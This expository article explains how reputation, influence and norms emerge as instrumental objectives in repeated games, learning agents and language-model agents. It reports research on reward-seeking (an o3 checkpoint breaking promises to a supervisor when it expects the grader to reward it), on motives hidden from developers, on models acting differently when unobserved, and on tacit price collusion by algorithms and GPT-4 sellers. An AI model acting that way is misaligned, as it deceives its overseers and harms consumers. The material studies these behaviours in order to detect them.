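# Instrumental objectives from repeated interaction: influence, reputation and norm adaptation

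## Repeated games, learning agents and kinds of goal

An instrumental objective is something an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. Agents that repeatedly interact with the same others may develop instrumental objectives that nobody gave them, such as guarding their reputation, holding on to influence and following local norms. Economists use the theory of repeated games to study how this happens, and computer scientists use reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training an agent by trial and reward.

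Suppose the owner of a market stall pays a trader a fixed commission on each watch sold and nothing else. A watch with a weak spring earns the same commission as a sound one, so on any single afternoon the trader loses nothing by keeping quiet about the spring. After some months, though, the trader points out defects before customers find them, takes back watches that have stopped, and turns away a supplier with doubtful stock. The owner never specified this concern for a good reputation. It grew out of the commission because customers come back and talk to each other. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) introduces its subject with the same trade, noting that people distrust a watch offered by a stranger on a subway platform but have more faith in a bargain from an established jeweller.

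Adam Smith explained commercial honesty this way in his lectures on jurisprudence, in the part AdamSmithWorks publishes online as *Part II*. He said a dealer is "afraid of losing his character", meaning his good name. Someone who makes perhaps twenty contracts a day would lose more by appearing to cheat than he could gain by cheating one neighbour. People who seldom deal with one another are "somewhat disposed to cheat", and ambassadors are more so, because nations negotiate with each other only two or three times a century. Smith thought the Dutch more faithful to their word than the English, and the English more than the Scots, and he attributed this to the amount of commerce in each country, not to national character. The ranking was his impression, and he gave no figures to support it. The later theory depends on the variable Smith identified, which is how much future business an agent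 risks by its conduct today.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, the moves open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of moves. Payoffs are numbers that represent how much a player values an outcome, whether for selfish or generous reasons. The best-known example, the prisoner's dilemma, is named after a story in which a prosecutor questions two prisoners separately. Each can cooperate with the other by staying silent or defect by confessing. The trader and a customer can face the same dilemma if the trader can hand over a sound or faulty watch and the customer can pay in good or bad money. The payoffs in this version are 5, 3, 1 and 0, with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

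| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 instead of 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 instead of 0. Defection is therefore better whatever the other does, but two players who both reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3. *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines the game only by the order of these four payoffs. Some authors add that the payoff for mutual cooperation must be at least the average of the highest and lowest payoffs. Here that average is 2.5, so players who take turns exploiting each other get less per round than the 3 each they would get by cooperating.

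A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and calling an outcome an equilibrium does not explain how the players reached it.

In a repeated game, the players play the same game, called the stage game, over and over. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran an early example at the RAND Corporation in 1950, when they had two colleagues play a game a hundred times in a row. A history is the record of what has happened so far. A strategy is a rule that gives a move, or a probability for each move, after every possible history. One example is tit-for-tat, which is to cooperate in the first round and then copy the other player's previous move. Another is to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect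 forever.

Repeating a game greatly increases the number of possible strategies. Each round of the prisoner's dilemma can end in four ways, so there are 4 possible histories after one round and 16 after two. A player who plans for three rounds, without randomising, must choose one move for the first round, one for each of the 4 histories that could precede the second, and one for each of the 16 that could precede the third. That makes 21 choices between two moves, or 2²¹ strategies, a little over two million, compared with two in the single-round game.

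To compare strategies one has to add up payoffs that arrive at different times. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a payoff in the next round counts against one now. If a player receives u₀ in the first round, u₁ in the second and so on, the total is

u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …

With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 in every round forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, and a payoff of 1 in every round is worth 10. Mailath and Samuelson multiply such totals by 1 − δ to get back the averages per round, 3 and 1. The factor δ can represent either impatience or the chance that there will be another round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash pointed out in written comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment that the two readings are equivalent. On the second reading, δ = 0.9 means that the relationship has a one-in-ten chance of ending after each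 round and lasts ten rounds on average.

The definition of equilibrium is the same, except that players now choose whole strategies. Two players who always defect are still in equilibrium, since a lone cooperative move would earn 0 instead of 1 and would not change what the partner does next. Cooperative equilibria also exist if δ is high enough. They are possible because strategies can respond to past conduct, though no rule requires them to. Mailath and Samuelson observe that the game remaining after any history of an infinitely repeated game is identical to the game at the start. A past defection therefore matters only if somebody's strategy responds to it, just as the trader's record matters only because customers use it to choose a stall.

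### Agents that learn from reward

Game theorists usually start from the strategies and ask which of them form an equilibrium, whereas reinforcement learning starts from an agent that does not yet have a good strategy. In the standard set-up, which Murphy (2024) lays out in full in *Reinforcement Learning*, an agent interacts with an environment that consists of everything outside it, including other agents. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, and receives a numerical reward, which the reward function determines from the state and action. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random with set probabilities. Reinforcement learning is any method that uses this experience to change the policy so that the expected sum of rewards increases.

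A learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma could use the previous round's pair of moves as its state. There are four such pairs, plus the opening round, so a deterministic policy is a table with five entries. Tit-for-tat is one such table. A policy is thus a strategy in the game-theoretic sense, though it often depends on only part of the history.

The sum of rewards from some step onward is the return, and it has the same form as the total above, with the letter γ in place of δ:

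G₀ = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = r₀ + γG₁

In Murphy's example with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after fifteen steps is worth 0.86 now, and the same reward after seventeen steps is worth 0.84, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

The value function gives the return an agent can expect from a state if it follows a given policy from there on. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat, both players cooperated in the last round, and the learner's policy is to always cooperate. With γ = 0.9, the value of that state is 30, of which 3 comes from the present round. The other 27 is the continuation value, the discounted payoff the agent can expect from the next round on.

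This split between reward and value helps explain the trader. The commission corresponds to the reward function. The good name enters only through the value function, because states in which customers trust the trader lead to more commissions. A designer can therefore write a reward function with no term for other people's opinions and still produce an agent for which those opinions have high value.

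However, an agent need not store any such estimate of worth. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) contrasts methods that learn the value of each action with methods that adjust the policy directly and select actions without consulting a value function. A trader that learned by the second kind of method would have gradually become honest because it earned more in the months when it dealt honestly, without ever estimating the value of its reputation.

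Besides the reward, designers choose the states, the actions and the rule for ending an episode, according to the same survey. Suppose a designer trains an artificial trader and ends the episode after every sale. The return then includes only the commission from that sale, so training gives the trader no reason to protect its reputation. If the episode instead covers a year of sales to the same town, training does give it a reason, even though the reward function is unchanged. So design choices that do not look like goals, such as when an episode ends, can affect whether an agent learns to protect its reputation.

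### Language-model agents

A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Engineers turn the model into an agent by adding ordinary computer code that builds the prompts, calls outside tools, tracks the state of the task and runs the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code a harness. The language-model agent is the model and the harness together.

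A language model by itself has no memory of earlier calls, so the harness has to supply any history through the input. The harness may paste a shortened log of past exchanges into the prompt, compress the log into a summary, or keep an external store that the agent can read. Without any of these, an agent that has met the same partner fifty times plays each round as if it were the first. Engineers can also continue training the model on the outcomes of its interactions, which makes lasting changes to its parameters. Repeated interaction can therefore shape a language-model agent through either its input or its parameters, but an objective that came from the input may disappear when the harness clears the log.

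A language-model agent also has its stated objective in two places, the reward used in training and the instruction in the prompt. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes training in reinforcement-learning terms, where the next token is the action, the prompt and the text written so far are the state, and the model's probabilities for the next token are the policy. A separate reward model scores the response. For instructions in the prompt, *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a language-conditioned policy, which takes a state and an instruction and returns probabilities over actions.

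The reward and the instruction may come from different people and have different content. An AI company might train a model to produce replies that people rate as helpful, and a shop might later instruct it to sell as many watches as possible. If the agent warns a customer about a weak spring, the warning could come from the ratings, from the many honest shopkeepers in its training text, or from a log showing that customers who got a warning came back, and the warning alone does not show which.

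### Final goals and instrumental objectives

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and it may differ from the stated objective. The trader's contract specifies commissions, but the trader wants them in order to pay the rent and support a family. The trader's good name is also a means, although no one specified it. Whether an objective was specified and whether the agent pursues it as a means are therefore separate questions, and each needs its own evidence. An emergent objective is one that an agent's behaviour serves although no one specified it, whether or not the agent pursues it for its own sake.

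In game theory, a player's stated objective and final goal are the same by construction, because the payoffs are supposed to include everything the player cares about. A player that protects its reputation therefore does so for the sake of payoffs, unless the modeller has included a taste for reputation in them. A trained agent's final goal may differ from its reward, which is the quantity that training increased. Depending on the agent, it may pursue reward, something that correlated with reward during training, or nothing that could sensibly be called a goal.

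An instrumental objective can also stop serving the goal that motivated it. On the stall's last day, with a tourist as the last customer, a trader who valued a good name only for the business it brought no longer has a reason to mention the weak spring, while a trader who has come to value honest dealing for its own sake will still mention it. The two might have behaved identically on every earlier day. Internalisation is the change that turns the first trader into the second, so that the agent keeps pursuing an objective after it has stopped being useful.

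Reputation is what others expect an agent to do, given what they know of its past. The trader's reputation consists of its customers' expectations, so the trader can influence it only through what customers see and tell each other.

Influence is an agent's ability to change what other agents do, learn or want. Repeated games allow a simple form of it, because a player can reward or punish its partner's last move and so affect the partner's next one.

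A convention is a shared pattern that each person follows because the others do, such as setting up on the side of the square where buyers already look for watches. A norm is a shared pattern that people uphold through approval and punishment. If the stallholders disapprove of calling out to a neighbour's customer, they may refuse to mind the stall of a newcomer who does it while the newcomer is at lunch, and the newcomer may stop for that reason alone.

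## What it means for an objective to emerge

Suppose the owner of the market stall replaces the trader with a software agent, trains it on a year of sales, and finds that it warns customers about weak springs. The owner might say that the agent now has the goal of keeping a good reputation. That claim could mean several things, and evidence for one meaning may not support another.

The stated objective is what the owner wrote down, such as an instruction to sell as many watches as possible. The training signal is the number the training program used to adjust the agent, here the commission on each sale. An incentive is a fact about the market. Customers return to an honest stall, so warnings raise commissions, and would do so even if the agent were too simple to learn this. A regularity in behaviour is a pattern an observer can record, such as the agent mentioning the spring in nine out of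 ten sales. The agent may also represent a goal internally, meaning that some part of it represents its reputation and steers its choices. Such an agent would look for another way to protect its reputation if warnings stopped working.

An objective can emerge without being represented inside the system, though people easily infer a goal from the behaviour. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* notes that when AI systems reward hack, meaning they exploit flaws in a test to get a high score, people often fail to distinguish the behaviour from the various motives that could lie behind it.

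### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, proposed a vocabulary for the steps between an incentive and a behaviour. They had in mind content recommenders, which score well by predicting what users will click on. A recommender can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for any change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behaviour. Some of these changes are welcome. For example, a good collision alarm changes its own data because drivers who heed it crash less.

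In their terms, an incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would improve performance, and otherwise *absent*. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and otherwise *hidden*. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it performs the behaviour, and otherwise *eschews* it.

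When training episodes end after a single sale, the incentive to deal honestly exists in the town but is hidden from the agent. Year-long episodes may reveal the incentive, but the agent may still not pursue it because it trained too briefly or found an easier way to raise commissions. An observer can't tell from the agent's behavior whether the incentive was hidden or was revealed but not pursued. Krueger and colleagues therefore built tests so simple that a learner could be expected to pursue any incentive revealed to it.

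*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses a formal definition of when an incentive can be present, taken from earlier work by Everitt and others. The definition is based on a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, including the agent's decision and its reward. For a single decision, the agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the reward. The trader can have an incentive to control customers' trust because a warning affects trust, and trust affects sales. If the arrow from trust to sales is removed, the incentive disappears. The diagram doesn't include a learning algorithm, so it can't show whether training will reveal the incentive.

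### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own past

In the main test by Krueger and colleagues, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own move from the round before. It cannot see that move, but its reward depends on it:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last round** | −0.5 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last round** | 0.5 | 0 |

Whatever the learner did in the previous round, cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. With a discount factor γ, cooperating therefore increases its total discounted reward if γ is above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so the learner should always defect. Cooperation counts as a failure in this test because a learner that cooperates is giving up immediate reward for future reward it was meant to ignore.

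The basic learner's policy was a single number that set its probability of defecting. REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes rewarded actions more likely, adjusted that number. On its own, this learner almost never failed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At set intervals, copies of the best-scoring fifth replace the worst-scoring fifth, and the program randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The reward table and the discount factor stayed the same, but large populations now often failed the test by cooperating. Failure was more common with larger populations (up to 1,000 learners) and shorter intervals. The paper reports these results as curves of average cooperation, not as a count of failed runs.

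Population-based training scored learners only on the last round of each interval, and cooperation appeared even when an interval was one round long, so judging learners over a longer stretch of time can't fully explain the cooperation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the copying also exploits a correlation between a learner's current and past actions. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round, and so tends to have a higher score. A lone defector among cooperators scores 0.5 in its first round, and the program copies it. In the next round it scores −0.5 because it defected in the round before, while the remaining cooperators score 0. Once the defectors no longer have first-round gains, the program copies cooperators again.

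A longer horizon can produce the same failure by itself. Krueger and colleagues replaced the copying with a second REINFORCE loop that maximised total reward over an interval, and cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one round.

They also found a failure without an outer loop. Q-learning keeps an estimate of each action's value, and with γ at 0 that estimate is just the average reward the action has earned. If the previous move were cooperation half the time and defection half the time, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, so the learner would defect. But this learner chose at random only a tenth of the time and otherwise took the action with the higher estimate, so it mostly repeated its previous move. Cooperation then usually followed cooperation and earned 0. An occasional defection earned 0.5 and could make the learner switch to defecting, but repeated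 defection earned −0.5 a round and soon made it switch back.

In 10 of 30 runs, the learner went on cooperating most of the time, with its estimates for cooperating and defecting both near −0.07. In the other 20, it settled on defection, with estimates of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. Cooperation persisted when Krueger and colleagues extended the runs from 3,000 rounds to 50,000.

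To get this result, they had to give the learner one artificial memory of defecting after a defection and set its opening state to cooperation. Without such a start, it always learned to defect. The one-in-three rate therefore does not indicate how often Q-learning fails in ordinary use, but the runs do show that a discount factor of 0 does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

They are also an unusually clear example of an objective emerging without a represented goal. The learner stored two averages of immediate reward, neither of which represented the next round. Its behaviour nevertheless served future reward and reduced immediate reward.

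A companion test replaced actions with predictions. The learner guessed two random numbers that each averaged 0, with a penalty equal to the squared error, so guessing 0 for both minimized the expected penalty in the current round. But if its guess for the second number exceeded 0.5, the first number would be exactly 0 in the next round. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current expected penalty and makes the next round easier. The learner also passed this test under ordinary training, and population-based training again led to failures.

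Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this with context swapping, which moves the learners between parallel copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates then helps whichever learner takes its place next, and the two may be competing to be copied. Swapping reduced failures to near the baseline in both tests, and every Q-learning run passed. The exception was populations of ten with an interval of one round, which still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

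### Recommenders that change their users

Context swapping did much worse in a simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues built with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article always raised a user type's interest in that kind of article, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. Users would therefore change under any recommender, so the experiment tested whether population-based training would make them change more. Over 20 runs, accuracy rose faster with population-based training, and users' interests drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only at accuracies above 60 per cent; below that, population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training. Context swapping made no significant difference to the drift. Krueger and colleagues thought it unsuited to this setting because the copies of the site develop different users,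 so the best recommendation in one may be wrong in another.

When Farquhar and colleagues reran the simulation with 100 random seeds, context swapping slowed the drift in users' preferences at first but led to more of it by the end. Moving between copies made the recommenders more accurate, and accurate recommenders show people the same topics more often. Their own method scored each recommender as though its choices had no effect on users' preferences. This removed the incentive to change those preferences and reduced the drift without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift remained, and even a recommender that chose at random caused a little, so an agent can change people's preferences without having an incentive to do so.

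Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, found something similar in a simulation with a different model of users. Recommenders trained only to get the next click also pushed users' preferences towards one spot, though less strongly than one trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement. On their measure of unwanted shift, the long-term recommender scored 35 per cent worse than the next-click one.

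Short-sighted training is also common outside simulations. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) says that most deployed recommenders are trained this way, and compares this to the standard training of language models on human feedback, if each reply counts as a single action. The learners in the 2020 dilemma had only one or two adjustable parameters, though, so it is unclear how far their failures carry over to language models. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, which shares an author with the 2020 paper, proposes running the dilemma on language models, preferably by training them further in it with γ at 0. It also warns that a language model, unlike the small learners, might cooperate because it has read about people who cooperate, and not because of the effects of cooperating.

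### Telling the cases apart

The agent may warn customers because somebody told it to, because warnings bring business, because it copies the shopkeepers in its training text, or because it has internalised the practice. In any of these cases it would behave the same way on an ordinary afternoon at the stall, so a tester has to change the conditions to tell them apart.

| Change | Stated | Instrumental | Copied from human text | Internalised |
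|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Remove the future:** this is the last sale | Still warns | Stops | Acts as people in the text do on a last day | Still warns |
| **Hide the action:** nobody can trace the fault to the stall | Still warns | Stops | Acts as people in the text do when unobserved | Still warns |
| **Replace the partner:** new customers ignore past dealings | Still warns | Stops once it learns this | Probably still warns | Still warns |
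| **Lift the sanction:** other traders no longer punish silence | Still warns | Stops if punishment was the reason | Probably still warns | Still warns |
| **Withdraw the instruction to warn** | Stops | Warns while it pays | Probably still warns | Still warns |
| **Retell the situation in unfamiliar terms** | Still warns if it sees that the instruction applies | Warns once it works out the payoffs | Becomes erratic | Still warns if it recognises a defect |

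The entries follow from the definitions, not from experiments. Removing the future, hiding the action, replacing the partner and lifting the sanction all help to identify an instrumental objective, but separating a stated objective from an internalised one requires a different test, such as withdrawing the instruction. Retelling the situation is meant to detect copying, and a commenter on the proposal to test language models suggested a version that uses a carefully chosen invented language.

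A tester also has to allow for how quickly an agent can respond to a change. An agent that reasons about its prospects can drop its warnings as soon as it hears that the stall is closing. The Q-learner in the dilemma could not take in such news and would have carried on until new rewards changed its averages. If warnings continue after the change, the agent may value them for their own sake or may not yet have learned the new conditions, so the tester should give it time to learn them.

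The agent's beliefs also matter. A language model told that it is unobserved may conclude that it is being tested, and models can give different answers in public and in private. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) addressed this by changing models' beliefs through further training, to test whether a model follows the wishes of its developers or those of its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. They trained one copy of a model on invented memos and articles in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed. The documents described what each party wanted but never how an AI behaved, so the model had no behavior to imitate.

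Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by using it. The researchers ran this test on checkpoints (versions saved partway through training) of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent. The gap also widened in a second task, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report.

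The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it predicted would score well, and this dependence grew during training. The evidence comes from a single training run, and the extra training may have had side effects. But it is much stronger evidence about the model's objective than a record of kept promises would be, because a model whose objective was honesty and one whose objective was a high score would both keep their promises whenever the grader rewarded honesty.

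### Many goals fit the same behaviour

One objection to talk of emergent objectives is that behaviour never determines which goal produced it. An agent that always cooperates in the dilemma against its past self may care about the future with a discount factor of 0.9, and so give up 0.5 now for a future gain it values at 0.9. Or it may ignore the future and like cooperating for its own sake, with an internal reward of 0.6 that exceeds the 0.5 cost. A reward function that is 0 everywhere also fits the behaviour, since every policy is then optimal.

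If a tester announces a final round, the agent that cooperates for the sake of future rounds will defect, while the agent that likes cooperating will not. The objection therefore holds for passive observation but is too strong for experiments. Still, an experiment can only rule goals out. If the agent defects, someone could still claim that it gets a private bonus for cooperating, but that the bonus vanishes in final rounds. To reject that claim, the tester would need another experiment or a preference for simpler explanations.

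Large trained models raise the same problem. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, argue that training favours any motive that leads to the behaviour it rewards. A model might want reward for its own sake. It might want power in the long run and behave well so that its developers deploy it. Or it might have several narrow motives, each suited to one kind of task. In their simplified picture of training, all of these can do equally well, though they could lead to very different behaviour after training.

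Mallen and Shlegeris describe an experiment that could distinguish a model that wants reward from one that wants to keep its influence. Developers credibly offer the model high reward for doing something harmful. The reward-seeking model accepts, even if it knows that the developers will then train the tendency away, while the influence-seeking model declines so as not to reveal its motive. Where no experiment is available, Mallen and Shlegeris rely on considerations such as simplicity and speed. One general motive may take up fewer of a network's parameters than a patchwork of motives, but the patchwork may need less reasoning for each decision. Nobody can yet say how much weight each consideration deserves.

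### Reward as a training signal and as a goal

A second objection is that "reward is not the optimization target". Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to reward, which need not be a desire for reward. In Mallen and Shlegeris's example, an AI earns reward by grabbing nearby trash. Training strengthens the circuits that led to the grabbing, and those circuits need not involve any thought about reward. Defenders of the objection compare this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants without making that their chief aim.

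de Font Reaulx finds a related tension in the use of reinforcement learning to model people and animals. Reward has to be simple enough to serve as an update signal, and yet it is also supposed to be what the agent is trying to achieve, and it is not obvious that one thing can do both.

The objection works against anyone who infers an agent's goal directly from its reward function. It does not refute the weaker claim that long training episodes favour policies that protect the agent's reputation, because an agent can follow such a policy without wanting reward.

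It also doesn't show that trained agents never pursue reward. One argument that they would not was that an agent early in training has no concept of reward, and so has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. But language models have usually been trained on a good deal of text about reward and graders before reinforcement learning begins, which weakens that argument considerably. The o3 results also count against it. Højmark and colleagues also cite work by Anthropic in which suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is direct evidence that a representation steers behaviour, which records of behaviour alone could not provide.

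It is still unclear whether such a model seeks approval as a final goal or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to cover both. A model that sought approval only to avoid modification would have no reason to continue once its graders could no longer modify it, but testing this would first require convincing the model that they couldn't.

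## How repetition gives an agent new goals

In a repeated game, the value of an action is its current payoff plus its continuation value. If the other players ignore the past, the continuation value is the same whatever the agent does now, so only the current payoff matters to its choice. If they respond to the past, the continuation value depends on the current action, so the agent has a reason to care how they will treat it later.

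### What good standing is worth

Suppose both players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 follow grim trigger, which means they cooperate until somebody defects and then defect forever. A player is in good standing while its partner is still willing to cooperate, and in bad standing after that.

A player that always cooperates earns 3 per round, a total of 3/(1 − δ). A player that defects earns 5 at once and 1 in every later round, a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

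3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ ≥ 1/2. The threat of punishment is credible because once one player defects forever, the other's best response is to defect too.

At δ = 0.9, good standing is worth 30 and bad standing is worth 10. Defecting gains the agent 2 once, but puts it in bad standing from the next round. Discounted by one round, that loss is 0.9 × (30 − 10) = 18, nine times the gain.

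| δ | Good standing minus bad standing | Discounted to the current round | One-time gain from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.86 | 0.86 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 198 | 2 |

Standing is valuable to a player only because the partner's strategy depends on it. It would have no value if the partner began to cooperate, or to defect, regardless of what had happened before. A player that protects its standing to influence how the partner acts has acquired an instrumental objective.

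*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the same condition for two competing sellers and extends it to defections that may go unnoticed. If the partner detects a defection with probability ρ, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + ρ) for the payoffs used here. A trader needs a discount factor of at least 2/3 if customers trace half of all faults back to the stall, and at least 0.8 if they trace a quarter.

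Punishment can deter defection without lasting forever. Suppose both players defect for N rounds after a defection and then return to cooperation. Each punishment round lowers the defector's payoff by 2, so the threat deters defection if δ + δ² + … + δᴺ is at least 1. At δ = 0.9, one round is slightly too few and two are enough. Short punishments also do less damage when somebody defects by mistake.

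A learner can respond to this incentive only if it connects an action with its later effects. In *Establishing Reputation Using Social Commitment in Repeated Games*, Crandall and Goodrich tested two simple learners in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation paid 24 and mutual defection paid 15. The learner that judged each action by the current round's result learned to defect against tit-for-tat and earned about 15 per round. The one that averaged the results of the current round and the next learned to cooperate and earned about 22.5.

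But looking one round further ahead was not enough when both players were learning, and two copies of the second learner ended up defecting against each other. Crandall and Goodrich therefore built an agent that taught such learners to cooperate, an early case of shaping how a partner learns. They wanted agents to cultivate a reputation, but wrote that "the goal is still payoff maximization".

### Many possible objectives

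Patient players can sustain many patterns besides cooperation in every round. In this dilemma, each player can guarantee itself at least 1 per round by always defecting. According to the folk theorem, if some sequence of moves gives each player an average payoff above 1, then some equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game yields the same average payoffs, provided δ is close enough to 1. It is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it.

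Some of these equilibria favor one player. Suppose the row player always cooperates and the column player defects in every third round, so that the row player averages 2 and the column player about 3.67. If any departure from this pattern leads to permanent mutual defection, two patient players will both keep to it. The column player's scheduled defections don't hurt its standing, and the row player must tolerate them to keep its own. Similarly, a group can sustain all sorts of customs and taboos, as long as every member does better by going along than as an outcast.

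Repetition therefore makes many instrumental objectives possible but doesn't determine which one an agent acquires. Two agents with identical payoffs and discount factors may end up protecting different reputations, one for fair dealing in its market and the other for submission in another. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, call repeated-game theory "an existence theory, not a selection theory". Predicting an agent's objective requires knowing how it learns and whom it has interacted with.

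### A known last round

Suppose both players know that the game will last exactly ten rounds. In the tenth round, there are no later rounds to influence, so both defect whatever has happened before. Cooperating in the ninth round therefore cannot earn cooperation in the tenth, and both defect in the ninth as well. The same argument applies to the eighth round and every round before it, so both players defect throughout and good standing is never worth anything.

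A game with a one-in-ten chance of ending after each round also lasts ten rounds on average, but the players never know which round will be the last. The argument therefore doesn't apply, and good standing keeps its value of 20.

Unravelling also requires the players to be sure of each other's payoffs and reasoning. Even a small doubt about the other player's type can restore cooperation for much of the game. Unravelling also depends on the stage game having only one equilibrium, as the prisoner's dilemma does, because play in the final round then can't depend on earlier behaviour. If the stage game has a good equilibrium and a bad one, players can reserve the bad one for partners who misbehaved earlier, so a good reputation stays valuable until the end.

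### Algorithms that set prices

Two sellers who compete on price face something like a prisoner's dilemma with many possible moves. Both earn more if both charge a high price, but each can gain for a while by undercutting the other. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high without any agreement because each expects its rivals to retaliate if it cuts its price.

Many firms now leave pricing to software. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), profit margins rose by 28 per cent in German towns with two competing petrol stations when both adopted pricing software, while prices did not change where a station had no local rival. Sales records don't show how the software would have responded to a price cut that never happened, but researchers can make that cut in a simulation.

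Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, did this with two Q-learning algorithms whose only reward was profit. Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price (the equilibrium of a single round) was about 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would have charged about 1.92. Each algorithm chose among 15 prices, received both prices from the previous round as input, and had a discount factor of 0.95. It had no information about demand and began by choosing prices at random.

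The algorithms usually needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. On a scale where competitive profit is 0 and monopoly profit is 100 per cent, they then earned between 70 and 90 per cent, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented.

Calvano and colleagues next forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round, then let both follow their learned strategies. When the two had settled at 1.78, for example, the rival lowered its price to about 1.54, whatever the size of the cut. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the cut reduced the total discounted profit of the algorithm that made it, typically by 3 or 4 per cent.

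Grim trigger never appeared. The algorithms experimented at random while they learned, so permanent punishment would eventually have trapped them in a price war.

Two further tests removed the conditions that make standing valuable. Without any memory of past prices, the algorithms earned little more than competitive profit. With memory but a discount factor of 0.35, their gain fell from about 85 per cent to 16 per cent, and the coarse price grid could account for up to 12 of those 16 points. At still lower discount factors the gain rose slightly, which the theory does not predict. Calvano and colleagues suspect that changing the discount factor also changed how fast the algorithms learned.

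These algorithms include later rounds in their estimates, unlike the Q-learner that Krueger and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0. The estimated value of keeping a price high can therefore include the benefit of the rival's continued restraint. The restraint was specific to each pair. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained algorithms with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

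### Language models as sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 in the same market. Two sellers, each run by its own copy of the model, set prices for 300 rounds. In every round, each copy received up to 100 rounds of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. The researchers prompted it to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or retaliation or revealing that the rival was also a program.

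Fish and colleagues ran two versions of the prompt 21 times each. The first added a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually sells more, and prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds. The second told the model not to undermine profitability, which led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and profits close to the monopoly maximum. In February 2026 they repeated the second version with GPT-5.2, and prices averaged 1.79.

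One experiment tested whether fear of a price war raised prices by restarting GPT-4 runs from early rounds, with a seller's notes replaced by a sentence about avoiding a price war. The next price was 0.039 higher on average, an increase of about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The notes therefore influence prices, but the sellers rarely mentioned price wars unprompted, doing so in only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans.

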